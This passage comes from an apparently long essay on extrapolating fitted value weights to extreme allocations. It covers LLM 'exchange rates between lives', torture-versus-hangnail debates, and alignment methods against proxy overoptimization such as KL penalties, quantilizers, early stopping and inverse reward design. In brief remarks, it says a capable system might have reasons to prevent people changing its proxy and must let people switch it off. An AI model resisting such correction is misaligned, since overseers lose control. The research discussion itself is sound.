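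The last row of the table is also an extrapolation. No two rooms differed in price by more than 1,600 Hong Kong dollars, so no choice could directly show a willingness to pay 92,562 for the club. The figure is so high because the formula divides by the weight on price, and Gemini almost ignored price when the user's company was paying. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and Reusens and colleagues could not estimate a rate.

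*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that assigning a single dollar value to each item could not explain a model's answers about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed rates come from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. From many such choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome. They concluded that larger models have more coherent values, and that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

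To calculate that rate, they described outcomes with different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They dropped any case in which the curve fitted poorly. Setting the utilities of N₁ lives in one country and N₂ in another equal gives:

N₁ = exp((a₂ ln N₂ + b₂ − b₁) / a₁)

If a is the same for both countries, the ratio N₁/N₂ is the same for any number of lives. Otherwise it changes with the number. Suppose a₁ is 0.4 for the United States and a₂ is 0.5 for Japan, and the rate for a single Japanese life is 10 American lives. For 1,000 Japanese lives, the rate would be about 56 American lives each. The curve also falls without limit as N approaches zero, so it can't describe an outcome in which nobody is saved.

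The exponential makes the rate sensitive to small errors in utility. With a equal to 0.5, a shift of 0.35 in one country's utility doubles the rate, and that shift is small compared with the range of the fitted utilities, which is about −3 to 3. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but an exchange rate could change a lot without lowering the correlation much.

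Critics also questioned the format, which made each model choose A or B. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model then valued lives in different countries equally. A ranking appeared only when the researchers removed the midpoint. A forced choice can reveal a real but weak tendency, though it can also make a habit of answering look like a value.

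The original question described the two options as observations about the world and asked which implied state the model preferred. Learning that ten Americans were saved doesn't imply that a Japanese person died. A reader who reran the experiment with a reworded question found much weaker preferences between nationalities. In the same online discussion, one of the researchers said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

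Models don't always act on the fitted utilities either. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility just over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure and reported a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries change with its deployment context. A rate of ten to one is therefore better evidence of how a model answers a particular question than of what it would do with real lives at stake.

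### Distance from ordinary life

None of these experiments tests an allocation far outside human experience. The Covid agents could only raise or lower restrictions among five levels, and the hotel rooms all cost between 1,600 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars. The reward models in the overoptimization studies scored text that people could read. Mazeika and colleagues' list of outcomes includes an asteroid that devastates the Earth, but it describes this in one line and gives no amounts of goods to trade.

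The overoptimization studies also need a trusted score to show when the true reward starts to fall. Researchers would first have to decide whose judgment could provide that score for an allocation nobody has experienced.

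## Whether there is a correct rate at extreme allocations

A rate extrapolated to an extreme allocation can be wrong only if some other rate is right. The earlier examples had a right answer by assumption, such as the planner's square-root curve.

Philosophers have debated the problem mainly through examples about pain and population, in which the amounts can be arbitrarily large. Some trust reasoning from familiar cases over direct intuitions about extreme ones. Others trust the intuitions, doubt that there is a correct answer, or look for the answer in what people would think after ideal reflection.

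### Why some philosophers trust the arithmetic

Suppose someone must choose between two years of excruciating torture for one person and a minute of mild hangnail pain for each of a very large number of people. Many people feel that no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. If they are right, no constant tradeoff rate can hold for all amounts, because under any constant rate enough hangnails would outweigh the torture.

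*Intuitions about large number cases* (Pummer 2013) calls philosophers who distrust this feeling "large number sceptics". They argue that judging the case reliably would require imagining billions of years of minor pain, which people can't do. Pummer lists Alastair Norcross, Michael Huemer and John Broome among them. Broome wrote in 2004 that such numbers "are beyond intuition", and he compared moral theory with engineering. People could judge a log bridge by eye, but they needed theory to build steel and concrete bridges across wide rivers.

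*In defence of repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) defends what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Huemer argues that the case against it rests on a bare intuition, which several factors could distort, and that theories designed to avoid it have even stranger consequences. He would prefer a billion people with slightly valuable lives to a million people with lives 100 times as good.

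The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this approach outside academic philosophy. In his version of the example, he chooses 50 years of torture for one person over a dust speck in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) restates the case for this choice in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

Scope insensitivity is one of Yudkowsky's main reasons. *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the target cost was the same for both. He concludes that the brain fails to multiply, so a weak reaction to a large number is little evidence of its moral importance. The waterfowl survey supports this, because the shoppers' offers hardly changed with the number of birds.

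But the same survey also weakens the starting point for an extrapolation, because its versions implied very different rates per bird and an analyst can't use arithmetic to decide which one to multiply. Extrapolation is the better method only if people understood the amounts in the cases it starts from.

Yudkowsky also notes that people who say no amount of money is worth a human life will drive an extra mile to save $10. Suppose the extra driving carries a one in a million chance of death. If a million people accept that risk, they save $10 million between them and on average one of them dies, so together they have exchanged a life for many small benefits. A critic can reply that the drivers chose to risk their own lives, which is different from torturing one person to spare others a minor pain.

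### What the arithmetic applies to

These arguments support a weighted sum of goods much less than they may seem to. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky multiplies lives by probabilities and prefers a 90 percent chance of saving 500 people to saving 400 for certain. He justifies this by saying that the value of saving a life does not diminish as the number of lives grows. He doesn't say the same of money or clean water, and he accepts that the value of a single event, such as a piece of music, may be complicated.

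A planner can therefore give every person equal weight and still assume diminishing returns to the goods in each person's life. If a million people each value x units of one good and y units of another at 1.1√x + √y, their total value is a million times that amount. Multiplying by a million doesn't change how the allocations rank, so the planner will still prefer 50 units of each good per person to 100 units of the first and none of the second.

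The arithmetic matters for Oregon's ranking of treatments. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky should accept that enough capped teeth are worth as much as a life, if the commission measured the benefits correctly. The people in Ubel and colleagues' study gave extra priority to saving lives when they chose directly. Someone who distrusts intuitions about large numbers would say that those choices were mistaken, not the sum.

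### Two extrapolations that disagree

Pummer grants that people can't imagine the largest numbers of hangnail pains, but he extrapolates what they would think if they could. Two years of torture seem worse than 4 years of minute-long hangnail pains, and just as clearly worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of them. If some larger number would seem worse than the torture, people's confidence that the torture is worse should start to fall as the numbers approach it, but for many people it doesn't. Pummer concludes that these people would still think the torture worse if they could imagine any number of hangnail pains, and that this gives them a reason to believe it now.

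An opponent could start by judging that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. Then 20,000 should be worse than two seconds, and so on. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so at this ratio about 1.2 million years of hangnail pains would be as bad as two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence in the ratio once the torture lasts minutes, hours or days.

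The 128-year comparison is little help in deciding between these views. At 10,000 hangnails per second of torture, 128 years of hangnails are only as bad as about two hours of torture, so someone who believed in the ratio would also find two years of torture obviously worse. Pummer suggests that people can imagine a full stadium of tens of thousands of people who each have a year of such pains. But 50,000 years is only about 4 percent of the amount needed to equal two years of torture. As with survey answers near the status quo, two very different curves make almost the same predictions over the range that people can judge.

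Pummer's reply about the ratio is stronger because it describes cases in which people's judgments change. These changes may mean that no number of hangnails can compensate for an hour of torture. Or they may mean that an hour of torture is much more than 3,600 times as bad as a second of it, so the number of hangnails needed is larger but still finite.

Other critics question the psychology behind large number scepticism. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds no convincing case for scepticism in scope insensitivity in contingent valuation, the limits of the brain's number systems or people's stronger response to single victims. In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, Vinding (2022) points to intensity neglect, a failure to appreciate how bad extreme suffering is. If people fail to appreciate both the number of hangnails and the horror of torture,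 their intuitions could be biased in either direction.

### Fifty small steps

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed an argument that connects torture to mild pain through a series of small changes. Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and lasts two years. A pain one tenth milder that lasts ten times as long seems worse. Reducing the intensity by another tenth and making the pain last ten times as long again seems to make it worse still. After fifty such steps, the pain has:

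- an intensity of 100 × 0.9^50, or about 0.5
- a duration of 2 × 10^50 years

If every step makes things worse, the faint pain is worse than the torture. Most people accept each step when they consider it alone but reject this conclusion, so they have to give up one of three claims: that every step makes things worse, that "worse than" is transitive, or that the faint pain is not worse than the torture.

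| Claim | Who rejects it | What they have to accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Every step makes things worse | People who share Pummer's intuition and keep the second claim | At some point, a pain one tenth milder isn't worse despite lasting ten times as long |
| If C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A | Temkin and Rachels | Rankings can go round in a circle |
| No duration of the faint pain is worse than the torture | Yudkowsky and other defenders of aggregation | Enough mild pain outweighs torture |

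The second claim is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, then A must be better than Z. Yudkowsky defends it in *Circular Altruism*. A person whose preferences aren't transitive could pay a small fee for each of a series of exchanges, prefer the new option every time, and end up with the original option and less money.

Rejecting transitivity would also rule out every objective function, not just weighted sums. Any function that assigns one number to each allocation produces a transitive ranking, so even a perfectly flexible neural network could not represent circular values. There may also be no best allocation for an optimizer to choose, because each one has another ranked above it.

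### A series that never reaches the extreme

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, found a gap in many arguments of this kind. A quantity can fall at every step without ever reaching a given level. For example, the series 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on always stays above 50. Temkin's 1996 argument assumed that a series of ever milder pains would reach one as mild as a hangnail.

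Parfit made a similar mistake about populations. He assumed that for any population with good lives, some larger population with slightly worse lives would be better. But repeating this step doesn't have to lead to lives barely worth living, because the acceptable reductions in quality may keep shrinking.

A simple formula shows how this could work for pain:

badness = intensity × t / (t + 1)

Here t is the duration in units of two years, so the torture has a badness of 100 × 1/2, or 50. For any pain, there is a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. But a pain with an intensity of 50 or less has a badness below 50 however long it lasts, so it is never worse than the torture.

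The fifty-step argument avoids Broome's fallacy because each step reduces the intensity by a tenth. It therefore needs a stronger premise, which is false under this formula. The first step works, since an intensity of 90 for 20 years has a badness of 81.8. The second step fails, because an intensity of 81 for 200 years has a badness of 80.2, and no duration would raise it to 81.8. Better-chosen durations would allow at most six steps, since a seventh would lower the intensity to 47.8.

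Broome thinks people find the stronger premise attractive partly because they confuse it with the weaker one. The weaker premise says that for every pain, there is some reduction in intensity that extra time can make up for. The stronger premise says that there is one size of reduction that extra time can make up for in every case. They differ only in the order of "every" and "there is", and Broome doubts that people can reliably detect such a difference by intuition.

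A positive tradeoff rate at every allocation therefore does not guarantee that enough of one thing can make up for a large change in another. For the torture, the formula gives a rate of 50 points of intensity for one more unit of time. At ten units of time on the same indifference curve, the rate is half a point. An analyst who kept the first rate constant would conclude that six years without pain are as bad as two years of torture.

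The formula sets a limit without a sudden jump in value or a rule that ignores lesser harms. Yudkowsky objects to rankings in which the slightest chance of affecting a serious harm outweighs every minor harm, because minor harms would then never influence a decision. Under the formula they can, because a guaranteed pain with a badness of 0.5 is as bad as a 1 percent chance of the torture.

To rule out such formulas, Yudkowsky needs his further claim that the value of saving one life doesn't depend on how many other lives exist far away. If badness levelled off as the number of people grew, as it does here with time, the importance of one person's hiccups would depend on how many strangers also had them, which many people would find hard to accept. Broome's argument shows that the weaker premise fails to prove that enough minor pains can outweigh torture, but it doesn't show that they never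 can.

### The additive fallacy

The claim that each life adds the same value regardless of the others is an example of a wider assumption, that each factor makes its own separate contribution to the total. The philosopher Shelly Kagan criticized this assumption in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If killing seems worse than letting die in one such pair, they conclude that the difference matters everywhere. This follows only if the assumption is true. Killing might be worse than letting die when the victim is an innocent stranger, but no worse when the killer acts in self-defence against a murderer.

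Tradeoff surveys use the same kind of comparison. For a person with U = xy, raising x from 5 to 10 adds 50 units of value when y is 10 and nothing when y is 0. A researcher who asked about x only when y was close to 10 would correctly find that x matters there, but could not conclude from this that x matters when y is 0.

Kagan argues against the assumption that goods contribute separately. Analysts who use a weighted sum assume this and also that each contribution is proportional to the amount of the good. In the function 1.1√x + √y, the contributions are separate but not proportional, and the same is true of the logarithmic model in the water survey. Kagan's argument therefore also applies to some of the curves analysts use instead of a weighted sum.

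Researchers can test whether goods interact by repeating a comparison at different levels of the other goods, but they can't do this at levels nobody has experienced. Extrapolating to those levels requires some other reason to expect that each good's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Such a reason is at least plausible for people who live far apart and never affect each other, but much less plausible for clean water, health and money in a single life.

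### Whether anything settles the answer

There may be no correct rate at extreme allocations. If people construct their preferences while answering questions, as Lichtenstein and Slovic argued, they do not yet have a preference about an allocation they have not considered.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. The lines share part of their route, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes until they separate. Utilitarian and religious theories agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people developed both to fit the same familiar judgments. In Alexander's deliberately absurd extremes, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin and the believer spends eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

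This comparison shows that familiar judgments don't determine what is best at the extremes, but one of the theories could still be true. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, goes further in a series of posts called "Reducing Goodhart", arguing that people don't have a set of true values to be discovered. Anyone who infers values from behaviour has to decide what counts as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times, and the values they infer depend on those decisions.

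On Steiner's view, there may be no right answer at a corner, so it can be a mistake to say that a weighted sum gives the wrong one. Some comparisons are still clear, since all four value functions with a rate of 1.1 at (50, 50) rank (60, 45) above the status quo. But two of them rank (100, 0) above the status quo and two rank it below. If nothing makes one of the functions correct, the choice between them is arbitrary, and an optimizer that moves to (100, 0) has made that choice for people.

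A more limited version of this view says that "better than" is vague, like "heap". One grain of sand is not a heap and a million grains are, but nobody can say which grain makes the difference. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the series leading to the Repugnant Conclusion has the same structure. Broome replies that a boundary can be sharp and still be impossible to find. In a row of coins, each coin might be heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect. There is still an exact point at which the coins drop below the average weight. Our inability to say how many hangnails are as bad as a torture is therefore weak evidence that no such number exists.

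Readers of Carlsmith's essay objected that people's values also conflict in ordinary cases, as politics shows. One argued that if slightly different values made others dangerous, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems false. Another replied that everyday life keeps people within a range where they share important concerns. For example, almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

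This objection matters for any weight that describes a group. Suppose half the population would give up two units of y for one unit of x, and the rest would give up only half a unit. Each person may have a definite rate, but the group has no single rate, even at the status quo, until someone chooses a rule for combining individual rates. Surveys can measure this disagreement, but they can't determine the correct rate if there isn't one.

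### What people would judge on reflection

People who think there is a correct answer but don't trust current intuitions often define that answer as what people would judge under better conditions. Pummer relies on this idea in asking what people would think if they could imagine any number of hangnails. Yudkowsky also describes moral progress as using some intuitions to correct others.

Anyone who uses this standard has to specify whose judgments to start with, what information and abilities to add, how to resolve conflicts between judgments, and when reflection is complete. These choices could affect the result. Someone who considers the fifty steps first may become committed to them, while someone who starts with the torture may reject one of the steps.

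The steps also show why people could reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Temkin have both thought hard about such examples, and they removed the contradiction by giving up different claims. Consistency alone doesn't determine which claim people should give up.

Carlsmith gives a more general reason to doubt that people will agree after reflection. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI system's values could develop in many directions, since observation corrects false predictions but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits familiar cases and fails elsewhere. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to people too. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would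 prefer it empty.

Carlsmith calls strong convergence between people a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", but does not claim it is false. He expects many people's ideal futures to be far better than a worthless one, and has guessed elsewhere that slightly different versions of the same person would often reach the same values.

Even if people end up with slightly different values, they may not mind each other's choices very much. Suppose one person values 1.1x + y and another values 0.9x + y, and they have 100 units to divide between the goods. The first would put everything into x and the second everything into y, but each would lose only about 10 percent of the best possible value under the other's choice. Someone with U = xy, who needs both goods, would lose everything under either choice. Yudkowsky's examples of fragile values are of this second kind, because they completely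 remove something, such as boredom, contact with reality or consciousness. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are quite specific ways for values to be slightly different.

If reflection is the right standard, fitted weights are evidence about what people think before they reflect. They would be a good guide to an extreme allocation only if reflection changed people's answers little or in a predictable direction. Strong agreement in a survey would not be enough, because people can share an intuition about a large number and all abandon it after thinking it through.

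## Ways to keep weights tied to judgment as the allocation moves

Developers can avoid relying on one set of weights all the way to an extreme allocation. They can collect new judgments as the allocation changes, limit how far it moves, or make the optimizer allow for several possible sets of weights. They can also ask people about extreme allocations in advance, or build a system without fixed weights.

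### Asking again after each step

Suppose the planner has 100 units to divide between x and y, and people's values follow the square-root function with a rate of 1.1 at (50, 50). Each unit of y given up yields one unit of x, so moving towards x is worthwhile as long as the rate is above 1. The planner moves five units, to (55, 45), and asks people for their rate again. They now say a unit of x is worth about 1.00 units of y, so the planner stops. The best allocation has 54.75 units of x, and this single step achieves more than 99 percent of the possible gain.

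The planner doesn't need to know the shape of the curve, because each new answer shows how the slope has changed. But any bias in the question recurs each time it is asked. If the wording triples every rate, people report 3.3√(y/x) instead of 1.1√(y/x). With small steps, the planner then stops only when x reaches about 92, where people are almost 10 percent worse off than at the status quo, compared with 26 percent worse off at the corner.

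Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a version in which a person can give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. They show that these updates alone don't guarantee any benefit. In the worst case, the robot could destroy a large amount of a good missing from its proxy, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before anyone reacts, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. To get a better result, they must assume either that the robot doesn't waste resources or that it can hold some goods constant.

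Their strongest result makes both assumptions and uses what they call the sensitivity of a good:

sensitivity = extra value from a little more of the good / extra resources it takes

At each step, the person gives the robot a proxy that covers only the most and least sensitive goods, and the robot leaves the rest unchanged. If value is concave and some further conditions hold, this process converges to the best possible allocation.

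In the earlier recommendation system example, the squares of the four goods can add up to at most 100, so the sensitivity of a good with s units is 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being each have a sensitivity of about 0.07.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
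| After trading diversity for revenue | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After trading well-being for engagement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The allocation reaches the best total after two rounds, although neither proxy covers more than two goods. Optimizing a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement reaches the same allocation but then moves past it.

Neth objects that the method assumes away the reason for using a proxy. Any good might become the most or least sensitive one, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how much each good contributes to true value, and the robot has to hold goods constant even if nobody can measure them. The result also relies on the compactness condition, which Neth rejects as too strong.

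The second requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because people only need to compare tradeoff rates with relative costs to find the most and least sensitive goods, and surveys can estimate tradeoff rates. The first and third are harder to avoid. For example, a water agency can't hold a species' population constant if nobody has counted it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees for a robot that trades away goods outside its proxy hold only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people can respond. A national survey can take months, and an optimizer that waited for one after every step would lose much of its speed advantage. People must also remain able to change the proxy, which a capable system might have reasons to prevent.

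### Getting used to each new allocation

These guarantees assume that people's underlying values stay the same. Suppose instead that people get used to each new allocation and keep reporting their initial rate of 1.1. They will approve ten steps of five units each and end up at (100, 0). They would have refused this allocation if the planner had proposed it at the start, because it was far worse than the status quo by their original standards. Similarly, in the series of slightly milder pains, people accept each step but reject the final outcome.

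If people's judgments change as the allocation moves, it isn't obvious which should count. People may have learned to live well with little of y, or they may have forgotten what they lost. At each step, an agency could ask people to compare the new allocation with the original as well as with the previous one. It could also leave some regions at the original allocation and survey people both there and in the regions that changed. Neither method would settle whose standards are right, but the agency could at least treat a growing gap between the two sets of answers as a sign that people's standards had moved.

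Loss aversion can instead end the process too soon. If people count losses 10 percent more heavily than gains, they will refuse even the first step, from (50, 50) to (55, 45).

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another approach is to keep the original weights and restrict how far the optimizer can move. AI developers commonly do this with a penalty. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give the standard form, in which a model maximizes:

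expected reward − λ × KL divergence from a reference model

The reference model represents familiar behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The model behaves much like the reference model when λ is large, but almost always produces the output with the highest reward when λ is very small.

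Another way to limit optimization is to use a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks familiar behaviours by their score and picks at random from the top fraction. Marklund and colleagues list it among ways to limit the harm from a faulty objective. Picking from the top 10 percent, for example, makes any behaviour at most ten times as likely as it was before, so the average harm can rise at most tenfold, whatever errors the score contains.

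Both methods apply to the earlier three-output example, where output C is rare and the least acceptable but has the highest reward.

| Method | Chance of C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.74 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Quantilizer, top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

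Each method helps at a moderate setting and does harm at an extreme one. Choosing the setting requires knowing how common and how bad outputs like C are, and a developer who knew that could simply correct the reward.

Restricting the optimizer also gives up gains. Suppose the planner allows no more than 55 units of x because nobody has judged allocations beyond that. If people's rate at (50, 50) is 1.1, the planner loses almost none of the possible gain. If it is 1.5, the best allocation has 69 units of x, and the planner gets only 44 percent of the possible gain. When the status quo is bad, as it is for someone with a serious illness, most worthwhile improvements may lie outside the familiar range.

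The effect of a distance penalty on good options also depends on whether developers measure distance by methods or by results. A new treatment plant that cleans a river at a tenth of the usual price uses an unfamiliar method to produce a familiar result. A penalty on unfamiliar methods would discourage the plant, along with methods that clean the water by killing everything in it. A penalty on unfamiliar results would discourage only the harmful methods, provided the measured results included whether the fish survived.

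### Stopping early

An optimizer can also optimize the proxy as usual and stop before this starts to lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stopping rule based on how wrong the proxy could be, measured as the angle θ between the proxy and true rewards. When θ is zero, the two rewards rank all behaviours in the same order.

The rule comes from picturing the behaviours open to an agent as a shape with flat sides. Training moves the agent in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the agent reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, so the proxy rises more slowly. Each turn may also take the agent in a direction that lowers the true reward. The rule is to stop training once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. With a θ of 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising less than half as fast as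 it would with no sides in the way.

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With early stopping, the true reward never fell, but the agents lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, given that about four fifths of the experiments showed no such fall even without early stopping. The researchers therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding the fall is essential.

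The guarantee also requires an upper limit on θ. If the limit is too high, the agent stops earlier than necessary but remains safe, whereas a limit that is too low can lead to a result as bad as with no stopping rule. The paper suggests estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. That is reasonable for familiar situations, but the limit has to hold for every situation the agent can reach, including allocations that no expert has judged.

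Neth's version, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Neth acknowledges that this may be hard to tell, that harm may appear late, and that a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. An AI system would also have to let people switch it off.

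The two-good example shows how much a delay could matter. With a rate of 1.1, the best allocation is barely better than the status quo, so people are unlikely to notice the peak. If they notice nothing until they are 5 percent worse off than at the start, the optimizer will already have reached 84 units of x.

### Planning for several possible weights

Developers can also treat fitted weights as evidence about what people want and allow for other weights that fit the same evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. Alice expects only dirt and grass, and prefers the robot to stay off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not penalize.

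The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If w is a possible set of true weights, then:

probability that Alice writes the reward, given w ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

Here "true value" means value according to w, and β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to infer from the reward which weights Alice might have intended. Her environment had no lava, so every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, and the reward provides no evidence about which one she would want.

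Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot cautious by having it choose the route that does best under the least favourable of the plausible weights. Averaging over the possible weights would not make it cautious, because it would then behave as if the average weights were certainly correct. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes variants that apply the worst-case rule to each state or to a whole route, or compare each state's reward with a baseline.

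In simple simulated maps, the robot reliably avoided the lava. It did less well when a classifier first labeled each piece of ground as dirt, grass or target, because the possible weights were harder to infer from those labels than from the raw observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note the drawback that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

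An agency would face the same drawback. The best estimate of the value of a point of biodiversity is $10.70 a household, but if the agency allowed for a factor-of-three error and planned for the lowest figure, about $3.60, it would reject a clean-up that cost $5 a point.

### Two sources that disagree

Candidate weights can come from different kinds of evidence. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that books flights. Its owner says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant represents by valuing an hour at $9. But her past choices favour cheap flights and suggest about 11 cents an hour.

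| Flight | Value of an hour at which it is best |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

The second column is calculated from the prices and durations. What she says suggests the last flight is best for her, and her past choices suggest the first, but if her true rate is somewhere between, one of the other two could be best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that an assistant should treat all the intermediate rates as possible and ask her before it books. Researchers could likewise treat willingness to pay and willingness to accept as two measurements that may both be inaccurate.

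The main method combines behaviours instead of weights. It simulates what an agent would do under each of the two rewards, mixes the results in various proportions, and searches for rewards that would explain each mixture. Judged by the true reward, an agent that follows any of these rewards does at least as well as one that follows the worse of the two original rewards.

One test of this used a simulated kitchen with limited flour. One reward favoured cake and the other toast, while both gave a little credit for pasta. The main method led the agent to make dough, which can become either cake or toast, and then wait. A more cautious variant led it to save the flour in case its owner wanted pasta.

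Keeping options open in this way is especially useful for irreversible steps. But the agent has to assume something about what its owner wants, or it will never cook. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that trusting whatever both sources agree on causes problems when both are wrong about the same thing. This would happen with two surveys that share a misleading description of a river.

### Why the candidates can all be wrong together

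Caution across several candidates protects people only if at least one candidate is roughly right about the extreme. In the two-good example, suppose the planner considers every weighted sum with a rate between 1.05 and 1.20 and compares allocations with the status quo. The least favourable candidate gives x a rate of 1.05, which is still above 1, so the cautious planner moves to (100, 0). Adding more weights in this range would not change the result. If the planner adds the square-root function, scaled to match the weighted sums near the status quo, the least favourable candidate now gives each extra unit of x less value than the last, and the planner stops at about 55 units of x.

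The candidate rewards in *Inverse Reward Design* were all weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work unless one of the candidates is close to the true reward. They also assumed a simple model of the designer's mistakes and left systematic bias for later work. Wording and reference points cause this kind of bias in surveys.

Developers often use an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues calculate how much a larger ensemble helps when its members make similar mistakes. In their example, m models judge which of two answers is correct, and their scores have the same average, the same spread σ and a correlation of η. The ensemble is right with probability:

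Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1, a single model is right 84 percent of the time. Ten models with independent errors are right 99.9 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models are right 91 percent of the time, and adding more models can't raise this above about 92 percent.

Models trained on the same survey or comparisons are likely to have correlated errors, especially about allocations the data don't cover, so their estimates may be close together and all wrong. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight on each model using a small set of questions with known answers, which works for mathematics problems but is difficult for allocations where nobody knows the answer. Neth adds that even a varied set of proxies can leave out a good that nobody can measure.

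### Asking about extremes in advance

A developer could try to fill this gap by asking people about extreme allocations before the optimizer reaches them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that invents situations and asks a user to label them good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of situation: those its reward models disagree about, those they rate highest, those they rate lowest, and those least like anything the user has labelled.

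In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. The first reward model correctly predicted higher reward as the agent moved up and to the right towards the goal, but its predictions kept rising past the goal. The system therefore picked the upper right corner when it searched for the situations with the highest predicted reward. The user labelled that corner neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent had moved.

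The finished reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap, even when it started close to it. Agents trained only on situations they had encountered failed 75 percent of the time. But when the starting point was the same as in training, training on invented situations gave no advantage and sometimes made performance worse.

Questions about extreme allocations can be very informative. The four value functions with a rate of 1.1 at (50, 50) are hard to tell apart with questions about nearby allocations. But if a planner asks what equal split would be as good as (100, 0), the functions imply answers at least 20 units apart, so an answer that is off by a few units would still identify the right function.

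An error by a factor of three would not, and the survey evidence suggests that errors could be at least that large. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users who always gave the correct label. A real person might give almost the same answer for very different amounts, as the shoppers in the waterfowl survey did. The answer could also depend on whether the question describes (100, 0) as doubling x or as losing all of y. Such answers may be even less stable than those in ordinary surveys, because nobody has lived with either outcome.

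Reddy and colleagues found a related problem in a car-racing game. When their system was free to invent unrealistic scenes, a person found them hard to interpret, and the system did best when it kept to scenes that could really happen. In the simpler navigation task, however, it needed to be free to invent situations the agent could not reach from its starting point. The most informative questions may therefore be the hardest to answer. Reddy and colleagues also doubt that users could meaningfully judge long-term plans for a public transport system or a course of drug treatment. They suggest using AI assistants to break such judgments into parts, but those assistants would need reliable values of their own.

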